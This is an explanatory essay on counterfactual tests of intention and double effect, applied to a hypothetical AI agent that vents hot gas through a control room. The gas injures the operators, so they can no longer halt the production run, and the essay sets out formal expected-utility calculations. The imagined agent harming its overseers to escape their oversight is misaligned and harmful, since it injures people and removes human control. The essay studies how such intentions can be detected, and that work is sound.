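# Counterfactual tests of intention for AI plans that injure overseers and disable oversight

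## An AI plan that injures the people who could stop it

A counterfactual test of intention is a way to tell whether an agent aimed at an effect of its action or merely foresaw it. We suppose that the action would not have had that effect and consider whether the agent would then have acted differently. Philosophers use such tests mainly when discussing the doctrine of double effect. Under this principle, which comes from Catholic moral theology, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The distinction between intended and merely foreseen effects also matters in criminal law and in the ethics of war and medicine. Computer scientists have begun to define it precisely enough to apply to AI systems.

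In this example, an AI agent runs a factory and must get rid of hot gas partway through a production run. Plan A sends the gas through the control room, injuring the two operators on duty, who can then no longer halt the run. Plan B sends the gas up a chimney and hurts nobody. The agent foresees all of this when it chooses between the plans. The operators are its overseers, meaning people able to watch the agent and to halt or correct it. "Loss of oversight" describes only their lost ability to stop the agent, which a jammed door or a cut cable could have caused without injuring anyone.

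If the agent picks plan A, the injury to the operators could be its goal, though nothing in the case suggests that it wants people hurt for its own sake. The injury could also be a means, which is an effect the agent brings about in order to reach its goal, or a side effect, which the agent foresees but does not aim at.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give simple examples of a side effect and a means. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The loss of the car is a side effect, since it does nothing for Bob. A robot on its way to fetch coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The resistance is a means. The operators' injury resembles both examples. Like Alice's car, the operators happen to be where the heat goes. But unlike the loss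 of the car, their injury is useful to the agent, because a run that nobody can halt is more likely to finish.

An injury's usefulness to an agent doesn't settle whether the agent intended it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Philippa Foot (1967) compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with out-of-work gravediggers who pass on the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths. The merchants can reply that nobody's death was part of their plan, though Foot adds that law and morality would still count them as murderers. A merchant who also owned the local undertaker's would profit from both the oil and the funerals. His accounts wouldn't show whether he sold the oil in order to cause funerals. The funerals may have been a windfall, his whole purpose, or a second source of income he needed to make the trade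 worthwhile. The factory agent is in much the same position.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), an early attempt to build the distinction into software, counts an effect as a mere side effect if the goal could still be reached without the people or things involved in it. If the operators were not in the control room, the gas would still escape, and the run would be more certain to finish because nobody could halt it. The definition therefore classes the injury as a side effect, even if the agent chose plan A purely to silence the operators. The paper presents this definition as a first attempt, and it works well for victims the agent needs, such as a kidnapper's hostage, but badly for people who obstruct the agent.

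### Double effect and the two bombers

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* recounts. Augustine had held that killing in self-defence was not permissible. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, here the saving of one's own life and the death of the attacker, and that the defender may intend only the first. He attached a limit: a defender who uses more violence than the situation requires acts unlawfully. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* later set out four conditions for causing a harm in this way:

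1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, though it may permit it. If the agent could get the good effect without the bad one, it should.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to make up for the bad one.

The doctrine is stricter than people often think. Even when a harm is a side effect, the good has to outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, following Michael Walzer, who wrote on the ethics of war, adds that agents must try to keep the harm small, even at some risk or loss to themselves. Regret also doesn't turn a means into a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may be sorry about the leg, but removing it is still how the surgeon saves the patient.

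Plan A does badly by these standards whatever the injury was for. Finishing a production run doesn't justify injuring two people, and the agent could have used a chimney instead. It remains open whether the agent injured them as a means of finishing the run. Philosophers disagree about whether the answer makes the act itself any worse, but it does matter for judging what sort of agent is running the factory.

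The standard illustration is a pair of bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Jonathan Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, his Tanner Lectures of 1980, makes the two raids as alike as he can, with ten thousand civilian deaths in each and the same probability of causing them. Most of the obvious ways of telling the men apart then fail. Both expect the deaths, neither wants them for their own sake, and both would rather reach their goal without them. Both would also be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the tactical bomber because a low count would suggest that his bombs had missed.

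The two bombers differ in why they fly. Bennett takes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* the idea that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain their conduct. The terror bomber flies partly because he expects civilians to die. The tactical bomber also expects civilians to die, but that expectation is not part of why he flies. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on criminal law, makes a similar distinction. An intended effect gives the agent at least part of its reason for acting, and if the effect does not occur, the action has at least partly failed.

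The usual way to tell the bombers apart is therefore to ask whether each would still have flown if he had believed that no civilians would die. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, describes this kind of question as a common test among philosophers, though they word it in several ways and the wording can change the verdict. A test helps because unaided judgement is unreliable here. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford entry also covers, people were more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. Anyone who hears that a machine has injured two people will likewise be tempted to conclude that it intended to injure them.

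The counterfactual test is hard to apply in the factory case. If the agent had expected the operators to escape injury, it might have preferred the chimney, because unhurt operators could still have halted the run. That preference would make it resemble the terror bomber. But the agent might have favoured the control-room route for some other reason, such as speed, and used it anyway. Going further requires knowing how the agent compares its plans and what it believes depends on what.

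### Expected utility and causal models

A plan is a course of action that the agent could carry out. Researchers often refer instead to a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe. In the simplest account, an agent chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how preferable a result is to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a plan has an 80% chance of a result worth 10 and a 20% chance of a result worth 5, its expected utility is 8 + 1 = 9.

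A single number has the same problem here as the merchant's accounts. Plan A's total combines the value of getting rid of the gas with the value of being more likely to finish because nobody can halt the run, so two agents could reach the same total for quite different reasons. An agent might even count the injury itself as bad and still gain from it overall because it removes oversight.

We can use a causal model to distinguish the reasons. It consists of a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. A first sketch of the factory can use four variables: the route of the gas, whether the operators get hurt, whether they can halt the run, and whether the run finishes. The route determines the injury, the injury determines whether the operators can halt the run, and their being able to halt it makes the run less certain to finish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia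 of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and to work out what would have happened, or how probable it would have been. Intervening means changing one variable directly and working out the consequences. Suppose the operators had been wearing heatproof suits. We set the injury to "none", keep the gas on its route through the control room, and recompute. The operators can now halt the run, so it is less certain to finish, but the gas still goes through the control room.

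Ward and colleagues prove that, in models of this kind, an agent can intend an outcome under their definition only if a causal path runs from its decision to that outcome, and from the outcome to something that counts towards its utility. The wreck of Alice's car fails this requirement because no path leads from it to anything Bob values. The operators' injury meets the requirement because it leads to the loss of oversight, which leads to a finished run. However, this path shows only that the agent could have intended the injury. Whether it did depends on how much the path contributed to the choice, and working that out requires figures.

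The test uses the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues retell an old philosophical example in which Louis sets out to murder his uncle, loses control of his car on the way, and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle and did, but he did not intend to do it by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The factory case avoids this complication because the agent foresees all the relevant effects.

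### What it means for an AI to intend something

Researchers disagree about whether to speak of an AI's intentions at all. Ward and colleagues define intention by the reasons for which a system chooses its policy, and they argue that an observer can test those reasons in behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the system still acts to bring it about. If the coffee robot skips the trip for beans once there are beans on the counter, then having beans was the reason for the trip. The definition partly answers Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), which urged caution about using words such as "believes" and "knows" for systems that work so differently from people yet often sound like them. Shanahan accepted saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, since nobody takes the phrase seriously, and he left open whether a system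 built on a language model could warrant talk of beliefs and intentions. His *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explained that his concern was with how people use words, and that the need for caution about "belief" lessens as a system takes in more of the world and acts on it. An agent that reads gauges and opens valves does both to some extent.

From here on, "intends" has a purely functional sense. The agent intends an effect if expecting that effect is part of what explains its choice of plan. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following the philosopher Michael Bratman, lists some functions that identify an intention: it sets the agent the problem of finding a way to achieve it, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track whether its attempts are succeeding. On the same account, an agent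 need not intend every side effect it expects, so the fact that the agent foresaw that the operators would be injured doesn't settle whether it intended to injure them.

Saying that an agent intends an effect in this functional sense does not settle whether it has beliefs, is conscious, deserves blame or bears ill will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether AI systems have beliefs and similar stable states as largely an empirical question. On consciousness, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that human-like language is not sufficient evidence. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) makes moral responsibility depend on commitments and on a capacity to attribute actions to oneself, and an agent could intend an effect in the functional sense while lacking both. Kamm separates intent from motive, pointing out that a person can intend to kill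 out of hatred or out of kindness. Similarly, the factory agent could intend to injure the operators while being indifferent to them.

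## Three ways to ask the counterfactual question

There are three ways to test whether an agent intended a harm. We can suppose that its plan would not cause the harm and ask whether the agent would change the plan. We can suppose the same thing and ask whether the agent would lose any reason for the plan. Or we can suppose that the plan would still cause the harm, but that some other plan would cause it too. The three tests agree about the two bombers, which is probably why people confuse them. They can disagree about the factory agent, because the operators' injury is useful to it but may not be why it chose plan A.

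### Would the agent have chosen another plan?

Under the choice test, an agent intends an effect if it would have chosen another plan had the effect been absent. Suppose the terror bomber had learned that every civilian in the town had left for the day. He would have stayed on the ground or picked another town, because the raid would no longer have demoralised the enemy, so by this test he intended the deaths. The tactical bomber would still have flown, because he would still have had a munitions factory to destroy, so he did not intend the deaths.

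Suppose the factory agent had expected the operators to stay unhurt. If it would then have used the chimney, by the same test it intended the injury.

The choice test has trouble with agents that have more than one sufficient reason to act. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff describes someone who returns a lost wallet to get the reward he expects. He learns that there is no reward but returns it anyway, because he thinks lost property should go back to its owner. By the choice test, he never intended to get the reward. That is hard to accept, since the reward alone would have been enough to make him return the wallet. Duff's solution is to describe the man's aim more fully, as getting the reward or returning the property, either of which would satisfy him. But an observer who sees only that he returned the wallet can't tell whether the reward mattered to him. By the choice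 test, a factory agent that had two sufficient reasons for plan A, speed and freedom from interruption, would likewise not count as intending the injury.

### What to hold fixed

"Imagine that nobody gets hurt" is an incomplete instruction, because it leaves open what else changes. Bennett shows that whether the bombers would still fly depends on how we fill this in. Suppose we change only their belief about the deaths and whatever logically follows from it. The terror bomber still believes that his raid will break the enemy's morale, so he flies, and so does the tactical bomber. Suppose instead that we change everything the bombers would infer from the absence of deaths. The tactical bomber believes that he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so if nobody is going to die, he concludes that the factory will survive, and he cancels his raid, as the terror bomber does.

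Bennett's remedy is to suppose that nobody dies and change only what the deaths would have caused. Without deaths there is no loss of morale, so the terror bomber has no reason to fly. The munitions factory still blows up, because its destruction didn't depend on the deaths, so the tactical bomber still flies. Bennett says he can't see why anyone should give moral weight to a difference that takes this much care to bring out, but he accepts that it separates the two intentions.

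The same three ways of asking the question apply to the AI agent's factory. If we change only the injury, the operators are unhurt but somehow still can't halt the run. The agent has lost nothing, so it keeps plan A even if it chose plan A only to stop them from halting the run. If we reason backwards from the absence of injury, we conclude that the gas never reached the control room. Plan A has then failed to get rid of the gas, so the agent would drop the plan even if it cared nothing about oversight. If we change only what the injury causes, we get the heatproof suits case, where the gas takes the same route but the operators can halt the run.

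A counterfactual that removes the operators' injury must therefore also restore their ability to halt the run. Someone could instead imagine that a jammed door still prevents them from halting it, to test whether the agent wants the injury for any reason besides the loss of oversight. An agent that injures people only to stop them from halting the run would have no interest in injuring them in that case.

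This also helps answer a common complaint that counterfactual tests detect harm intended as an end but not as a means. As Markoč (2016) reports it in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, the terror bomber would be delighted, and would not try again, if the enemy lost heart and the war ended but somehow no civilian had died. The test then implies that he never intended the deaths, which can't be right. Markoč replies that the description leaves the bomber's intention open: he might intend to kill civilians as a means, to use them without harming them, or to bomb them without caring either way. Markoč concedes that his reply relies on a disputed assumption, that people intend only what they find attractive apart from its usefulness. Bennett's approach doesn't need this assumption. The imagined case removes the deaths but keeps the demoralisation they were supposed to cause, and if we remove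 both, the terror bomber would not bomb.

The agent's goal and its other beliefs, including mistaken ones, must also stay the same. A kinder agent might have used the chimney, but that isn't evidence about this one. If the agent wrongly thinks the chimney is slow, it must still think so in the imagined case.

Its options are easier to overlook. Di Nucci complains in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the standard story of the two bombers never settles what else each pilot could have done. He quotes Michael Bratman's remark that the pilot who bombs the munitions plant might also have bombed a school if that had been the only raid available. What a pilot would do with other options reflects his character and can differ from what he intended on this flight.

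In the factory case, the choice test requires the chimney to remain available. If it were blocked, the only alternative to plan A would be to abandon the run. The agent might then send the gas through the control room whether or not it would hurt anyone, because a run that somebody might halt is still better than no run. We would conclude from the test that the agent did not intend to injure the operators, even if it would have rejected an open chimney in order to silence them. A verdict holds only relative to the reference set, which is the set of alternatives we compare with the chosen plan.

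### Would the agent have lost a reason?

The reason test counts an effect as intended if its absence would give the agent some reason against the plan, even if the agent would still choose the plan. Kamm calls it the "Counterfactual Test". We suppose that the act would not cause the outcome, and consider whether this would give the agent "at least some reason" not to do the act, or to switch to an act that does cause the outcome. If so, the agent intended the outcome; otherwise the agent merely foresaw it, however certain it was.

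In Kamm's example, a state plans to bomb enemy combatants and expects to harm some civilians as well. Its agents then learn that the civilians will be safe. If this gives them a reason to call off the raid, or to pick an equally useful target where civilians would be harmed, they intended the harm. The terror bomber has such a reason and the tactical bomber does not, so the verdicts on both match those of the choice test.

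The reason test is stricter on the factory agent. If the operators had stayed well, the agent could not have been sure that nobody could halt the run. If the agent would count that against plan A at all, it intended the injury, even if it would still have chosen the plan because the control-room route is faster. The second half of Kamm's wording covers a case where the agent learns that the control-room route would leave the operators unhurt and switches to a corridor route that is no quicker but would burn them. The obvious explanation would be that the injury was useful to it.

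Kamm insists that carrying on with an act does not show that the agent never intended the outcome. An agent can lose one reason for an act and still have enough others. The man with the wallet lost a reason when the reward disappeared, but his sense of duty was enough. By the reason test he intended to get the reward, which seems right. Kamm wants this result because she is writing about the Genocide Convention, under which an attack can have a real military purpose and still be intended to destroy a group.

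She also holds the probability of the outcome constant when she separates intended outcomes from foreseen ones. If the terror bomber were sure of killing civilians and the tactical bomber thought it unlikely, a difference in their answers might come from the difference in probability rather than from their aims. Probability is a poor guide to aim in any case. Kamm borrows an example from the legal theorist Charles Fried, in which a man who wants to kill someone can find only a rusty gun that will probably not fire. If it fires and kills the victim, he has killed intentionally. A factory agent could intend an injury that it thought had a one-in-twenty chance, or merely foresee one that it thought certain.

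The drawback of the reason test is that reasons are harder to observe than choices. Sometimes a series of choices is enough to reveal the reason. In one of Kamm's hypothetical cases, a state passes over attacks that are unlikely to help destroy an ethnic group and carries out others that are likely to, though they are no more effective militarily. But if the state would have carried out the same attacks without that further aim, observers can't tell from its conduct whether it had the aim.

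Kamm suggests looking at records of how the decision was made. Suppose a record shows that someone objected to an attack because it had little chance of destroying the group, and that others gave weightier reasons for going ahead and reminded the objector that there was still some chance. If the group is then destroyed, the record is evidence that the destruction was intended, even though nobody expected it. Without a record, every additional reason for the attack makes that intention harder to prove, even a discreditable reason such as prolonging a war to keep a leader in power. A log would be the same kind of evidence if it showed that the factory agent rated the chimney lower because the operators would still be able to halt the run, provided that the log reflected how the agent really chose.

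The reason test may also count too many effects as intended. Duff imagines a teacher who fails Pat's essay because it deserves to fail, and who is also pleased that the grade will hurt her. Duff treats the hurt as a welcome side effect, since the teacher did not give the grade in order to cause it. The reason test gives the same result if "some reason" means a consideration on which the teacher was prepared to act, but not if it means anything that made the grade more attractive to the teacher. People can sometimes keep a welcome effect from becoming a reason to act, as when the teacher resolves to mark the essay on its merits. An agent that simply adds up the value of everything it expects makes no such distinction, so the reason test will count every foreseen effect that raises the total as intended.

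The two tests can give opposite results in a case Di Nucci describes. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy, and both believe that killing the children or destroying the munitions would do so, but neither can do one without the other. Di Nucci doubts that their intentions could then differ. If destroying the munitions alone would justify the raid, then under the choice test neither pilot intends the deaths, because each would fly even if no children would die. If the deaths would weaken the enemy further, then under the reason test both pilots intend them. The factory agent is in a similar position if it believes that venting the gas and silencing the operators both help the run to finish.

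Kamm thinks her test sometimes indicates an intention where there is none, since an agent can act because an effect will occur without acting in order to produce it. Markoč draws the same distinction, and so treats passing a counterfactual test as necessary but not sufficient for intending an effect.

### Would another plan be as good if it caused the harm too?

In the guarantee test, we instead leave the chosen plan unchanged and suppose that a different plan would also bring about the effect. Ward and colleagues informally say that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that another action also caused the outcome would make that action just as good for the agent.

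For example, if Bob were certain to get the insurance money whether or not he burned the garage down, he would no longer want to burn it, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues also describe a surgical robot that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. The patient dies, but the robot did not intend the death. Death was already certain without surgery, so guaranteeing it would not make withholding surgery any better.

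Suppose the civilians would die even if the terror bomber stayed on the ground. The enemy would lose heart anyway and he would have no need to fly, so he intended the deaths. The tactical bomber would still need to fly, because the munitions factory would still be standing. For the AI agent, suppose a steam pipe will burst in the control room if the gas goes up the chimney, so that the operators get hurt and can't halt the run under either plan. If the agent now finds the chimney at least as good as the control-room route, it intended the injury. If it still prefers the control-room route because that route is quicker, the injury alone does not explain the choice.

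An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them enough alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for only one of these benefits. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter. If she were guaranteed the deduction, she might still donate to get the other two benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore let the test guarantee a group of outcomes together, as long as no smaller part of the group would be enough to change the agent's choice. All three benefits then count as intended, but the newsletter does not.

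Removing a harm from one plan and guaranteeing it under another give the same answer in simple cases, but different answers when the harm helps the agent more under one plan than under the other. Suppose the operators would halt the run only if they noticed hot gas pouring into their room. They would have no reason to interfere if the agent used the chimney. The agent prefers the control-room route because it is quicker, and it expects the injury to stop the operators from reacting.

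If we remove the injury, the alarmed operators halt the run, so the agent switches to the chimney. By the choice test, it intended the injury. If we guarantee the injury under the chimney plan, nothing improves, because nobody was going to halt that run. The chimney is still slower and the agent still prefers plan A, so by the guarantee test it did not intend the injury. The tests disagree because plan A could not have worked without the injury, but the injury only solved a problem that plan A created and so gave it no advantage over the chimney.

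The two tests disagree in the opposite direction about the wallet. The man would have returned it without the reward, and he would also have returned it for the reward alone, so by the choice test he intended neither to get the reward nor to restore the property. If he could leave the wallet on the pavement and still get the reward, he would rather return it, because otherwise the owner would not get it back. If the owner were also certain to get it back, the man would have no reason to return it himself. Leaving the wallet is as good as returning it only when both outcomes are guaranteed, so by the version of the guarantee test that allows groups of outcomes, he intended both.

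### Success and failure

Other tests consider what must happen for the action to succeed, without using a rival plan. Duff's "test of failure", from criminal law, counts an expected effect as intended if the agent would regard the action as a failure without it.

Duff applies this to a man who is desperate to leave London and boards the first available plane, knowing it is going to Manchester. If it lands at Luton instead, he has still escaped, so he did not intend to go to Manchester. In a real case, a Mr Barrett set off a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends, and the explosion killed twelve people living nearby. His plan would not have failed if they had all survived, so Duff concludes that he did not intend their deaths. Duff still holds him fully responsible for the deaths and says that he killed the twelve intentionally. In Duff's usage, a person can do something intentionally,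 and be responsible for it, without having acted in order to do it.

If nobody dies, the terror bomber's raid fails but the tactical bomber's does not. Duff argues that the test should use what the agent believed when acting, even if the plan later succeeds without the intended means. In his example, someone writes to Pat asking for money and pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The writer still intended to deceive her, having believed when sending the letter that it would fail unless it did so. Similarly, the factory operators might escape unhurt but be too shaken to halt the run. If the agent had expected plan A to fail unless they were injured, it intended the injury, even though the run finished without it.

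The test of failure suits agents with a definite objective, such as making a hole in a wall. It is harder to apply to an agent that prefers a 95% chance of finishing to a 90% chance, because there is no clear boundary between success and failure. If the operators are unhurt, plan A has only gone somewhat less well than the agent expected. Duff's allowance for partial failure could cover this, but the test of failure then becomes similar to the reason test and has the same difficulty with welcome side effects.

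The theologian Germain Grisez and others who write on double effect use a far more permissive test. Under this test, as stated in *The possibility test for intentions* (Pruss 2020), an intention does not include an effect if an action done with that intention could succeed in full without the effect. Such success need only be logically possible, so it may depend on a miracle.

Pruss derives the test from two premises. The first is that an intention that includes an effect could not be the same intention without including it. The second is that an action can't fully succeed if something it was intended to produce does not happen. Together they imply that if there is even one possible case where acting on an intention fully succeeds without a given effect, the intention did not include that effect.

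Pruss finds the result uncomfortably strong. Suppose people trapped in a cave blow up a man who is blocking its mouth, and they intend to reduce him to single atoms. Pruss supposes that God could keep the man's soul attached to one of the atoms, in which case the man would not have died and the exit would still be clear. It follows that the people in the cave did not intend to kill him. Pruss tries to avoid this conclusion by appealing to "stretch goals", which people intend but can miss while still succeeding. He decides that an action that misses one has not fully succeeded, so he keeps the second premise. He accepts the conclusion about the cave and suggests that murder may not require an intention to kill.

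According to Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Grisez and his colleagues Joseph Boyle and John Finnis held that it is always wrong to intentionally damage a basic human good, such as life. This is why Grisez drew intention so narrowly. On their account, a person intends only an end and the means the person considers necessary for it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades intends to absorb the blast with his body but not to die, even though he is almost certain to.

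The result of the possibility test depends heavily on how we describe the plan. If the terror bomber plans to break morale by killing civilians, his plan can't fully succeed unless they die. If he plans to break morale by bombing their houses, it could succeed even if every civilian miraculously survived, so the test counts their deaths as unintended. The test doesn't help us decide which plan he has. The choice, reason and guarantee tests avoid this problem by relying on the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. They take into account the factory agent's belief that unhurt operators would be able to halt the run. Under the possibility test, that belief doesn't matter, because the operators could conceivably have been unhurt but asleep at their desks. If the agent's plan was only that nobody should halt the run, the test counts the injury as unintended, even if burning the operators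 was the only way the agent knew to stop them.

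## Working out the verdict for an agent that maximises expected utility

If an agent maximises expected utility, we can write its beliefs and preferences as numbers and calculate the verdicts of the choice, reason and guarantee tests. Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention for such agents, but agreement on a formal definition remains an open problem, according to the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems.

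### The factory in numbers

Suppose a completed run is worth its output and a halted run is worth 0. The operators can halt a run only under plan B, the chimney. The operators' injury has no separate value in these figures, so the figures are relevant only to the loss of oversight.

In Setting 1, the operators would never halt a run, so plan A is worth its full yield of 110 and plan B its full yield of 100. Plan A would still be worth 110 if the operators kept their oversight.

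In Setting 2 the outputs are the same, but operators who can halt a run do so with probability 0.2. Plan A is still worth 110, since nobody can halt it. Plan B is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Plan A without the loss of oversight would be worth 0.8 × 110 = 88.

Setting 3 is like Setting 2, except that plan A yields only 90. It is worth 90, plan B is worth 80, and plan A without the loss of oversight would be worth 0.8 × 90 = 72.

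The agent picks plan A in all three settings. For the choice test, we take the loss of oversight away from plan A and see whether the agent would switch. It keeps plan A in Setting 1, where it compares 110 with 100, and in Setting 2, where it compares 88 with 80. In Setting 3 it compares 72 with 80 and switches to the chimney. So by the choice test the agent intended the loss of oversight only in Setting 3.

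For the reason test, we need only check whether plan A gets worse. It loses nothing in Setting 1, 22 in Setting 2 and 18 in Setting 3. By this test, the agent intended the loss of oversight in Settings 2 and 3.

The two tests disagree about Setting 2 because the loss of oversight is a contributing benefit there but not a tipping benefit. A contributing benefit adds to a plan's value, and a tipping benefit is one without which the agent would have chosen a different plan. In Setting 2 the loss of oversight adds 22 to plan A, which is ahead by 30, so the agent would still choose plan A without it. In Setting 3 it adds 18 to a plan that is ahead by only 10, so without it the agent would choose a different plan. The choice test therefore counts the loss of oversight as unintended in Setting 2 and intended in Setting 3, even though the agent gains more from it in Setting 2.

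The choice test looks worse with more extreme figures. Suppose that plan A yields 101, plan B yields 100, and operators who can halt a run do so nine times out of ten. Plan A is worth 101 because nobody can halt it, while plan B is worth only 10. With oversight intact, plan A would be worth 10.1, which still beats 10, so by the choice test the agent didn't intend the loss of oversight. Yet that loss accounts for nine-tenths of plan A's value. Once oversight is restored, both plans face the same risk of a halt, so the result of the test depends only on which plan has the higher output.

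### A second sufficient reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give a starker example. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella will have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. At first, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would still plant the bomb if it were going to spare Sibella, but not if it were going to spare Rufus. The choice test therefore gives the right answer, that he intended to kill Rufus and not Sibella.

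Now suppose that Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and that each death is worth 50 to him, so the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest, the bomb would still be worth 50 because it would kill Sibella, so Louis would still plant it. If Sibella were wearing the vest instead, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. By the choice test, he intended neither death, even though the deaths are his only reason for planting the bomb.

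The verdict also depends on how likely Louis thinks he is to get caught. In the example, going to jail lowers his utility by 200. If he puts the risk at 10%, the expected loss is 20, and a bomb that kills only one of them is worth 50 − 20 = 30. He would still plant it, so the choice test counts neither death as intended. If he puts the risk at 30%, the expected loss is 60. The bomb is then worth 40 if it kills both and −10 if it kills only one, so he would call it off if either was going to survive. The choice test now counts both deaths as intended, even though Louis wants the same things as before.

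*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes the same problem using a plane owner who bombs the plane to collect on two insurance policies. Since either payout would be enough reason to bomb the plane, neither counts as intended. Ashton suggests, among other things, merging outcomes that have the same causes and that the agent values in the same direction. That would work for the two payouts, but in the factory, merging the extra output with the loss of oversight would remove the distinction we want to test.

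### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is a formal version of the guarantee test. In slightly simplified notation, an agent intends to affect the variables O by doing action a if there is a set of variables O′, which includes everything in O, such that:

(a) Σ Pr(s) · u(a, s) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) · u(a′, s, with O′ as under a), where the maximum is over the actions a′ in REF(a); and

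(b) no smaller set contained in O′ satisfies (a).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- s is one way the world might be, consisting of a causal model and a value for everything the model leaves to outside factors.
- Pr(s) is the probability the agent gives to s before acting.
- u is the agent's utility for the complete result.
- Σ means that we add up over every s the agent considers possible, so each sum is an expected utility.
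- REF(a) is the reference set, the alternative actions with which we compare a.
- "With O′ as under a" means that we imagine the agent doing a′ but set each variable in O′ to the value it would have had if the agent had done a.

The left side of (a) is the expected utility of the chosen action. The right side is what the expected utility of the best alternative would be if it came with the outcomes in O′. If the right side is at least as large, the agent has no further motive for the chosen action once those outcomes are guaranteed.

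Louis's case shows why the definition needs the larger set O′. Suppose O contains only Rufus's death and the alternative is not planting the bomb. Ignoring jail, planting the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth only 50, which is too little to satisfy the condition. If Rufus and Sibella were both going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 100, which is enough. Each death therefore belongs to a set that satisfies the condition, so Louis intended both.

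Condition (b), the minimality condition, excludes side effects such as the newsletter that came with Alice's donation. If Louis cares only about Rufus, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to make planting the bomb pointless. The set containing both deaths is therefore not minimal, and Sibella's death is excluded.

Minimality sometimes excludes too much. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies to get good grades and a job. Each has a utility of 10 for her, studying has a utility of -1, and the grades will get her the job. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would also get the job and would not need to study. The grades are enough by themselves, so the definition implies that she did not intend to get the job, although she wanted it just as much. They fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades give her, which makes the accomplishment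 and the job separate benefits that she intends. The fix works, but it shows that the verdict can depend on how someone builds the model.

### The verdicts

We can now apply the definition to the factory, with plan B as the only member of the reference set. The two outcomes that matter are the output of a completed run and the loss of oversight. In Setting 2, plan A is worth 110, and plan B has to reach that figure:

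- If we guarantee nothing, plan B is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80.
- If we guarantee plan A's output, plan B is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88.
- If we guarantee the loss of oversight, nobody halts the run and plan B is worth 100.
- If we guarantee both, plan B is worth 110.

Only the last of these reaches 110. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both outcomes, and the agent intended both.

In Setting 1, guaranteeing plan A's output raises plan B's expected utility from 100 to 110, which is enough. Guaranteeing the loss of oversight leaves it at 100, because nobody was going to halt the run. Adding the loss of oversight to any set of guaranteed outcomes makes no difference, so the agent did not intend it.

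In Setting 3, plan B needs an expected utility of only 90. Guaranteeing the loss of oversight raises it from 80 to 100, while guaranteeing plan A's output would lower it to 0.8 × 90 = 72. So the agent intended the loss of oversight and not the output, which makes sense because plan A produces less than plan B.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plan A | 110 | 110 | 90 |
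| Value of plan B | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Value of plan A without loss of oversight | 110 | 88 | 72 |
| Choice test | Unintended | Unintended | Intended |
| Reason test | Unintended | Intended | Intended |
| Guarantee test, as formally defined | Unintended | Intended | Intended |

The formal version of the test can guarantee several outcomes together, and this affects the verdict. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition but summarises it as one question: would the agent have chosen differently if the outcome had been guaranteed to occur regardless? In Setting 2 the answer for the loss of oversight is no, because the chimney would be worth 100 and the agent would still prefer plan A at 110. Someone who applied only this question would conclude that the loss of oversight was unintended, although the full definition counts it as intended.

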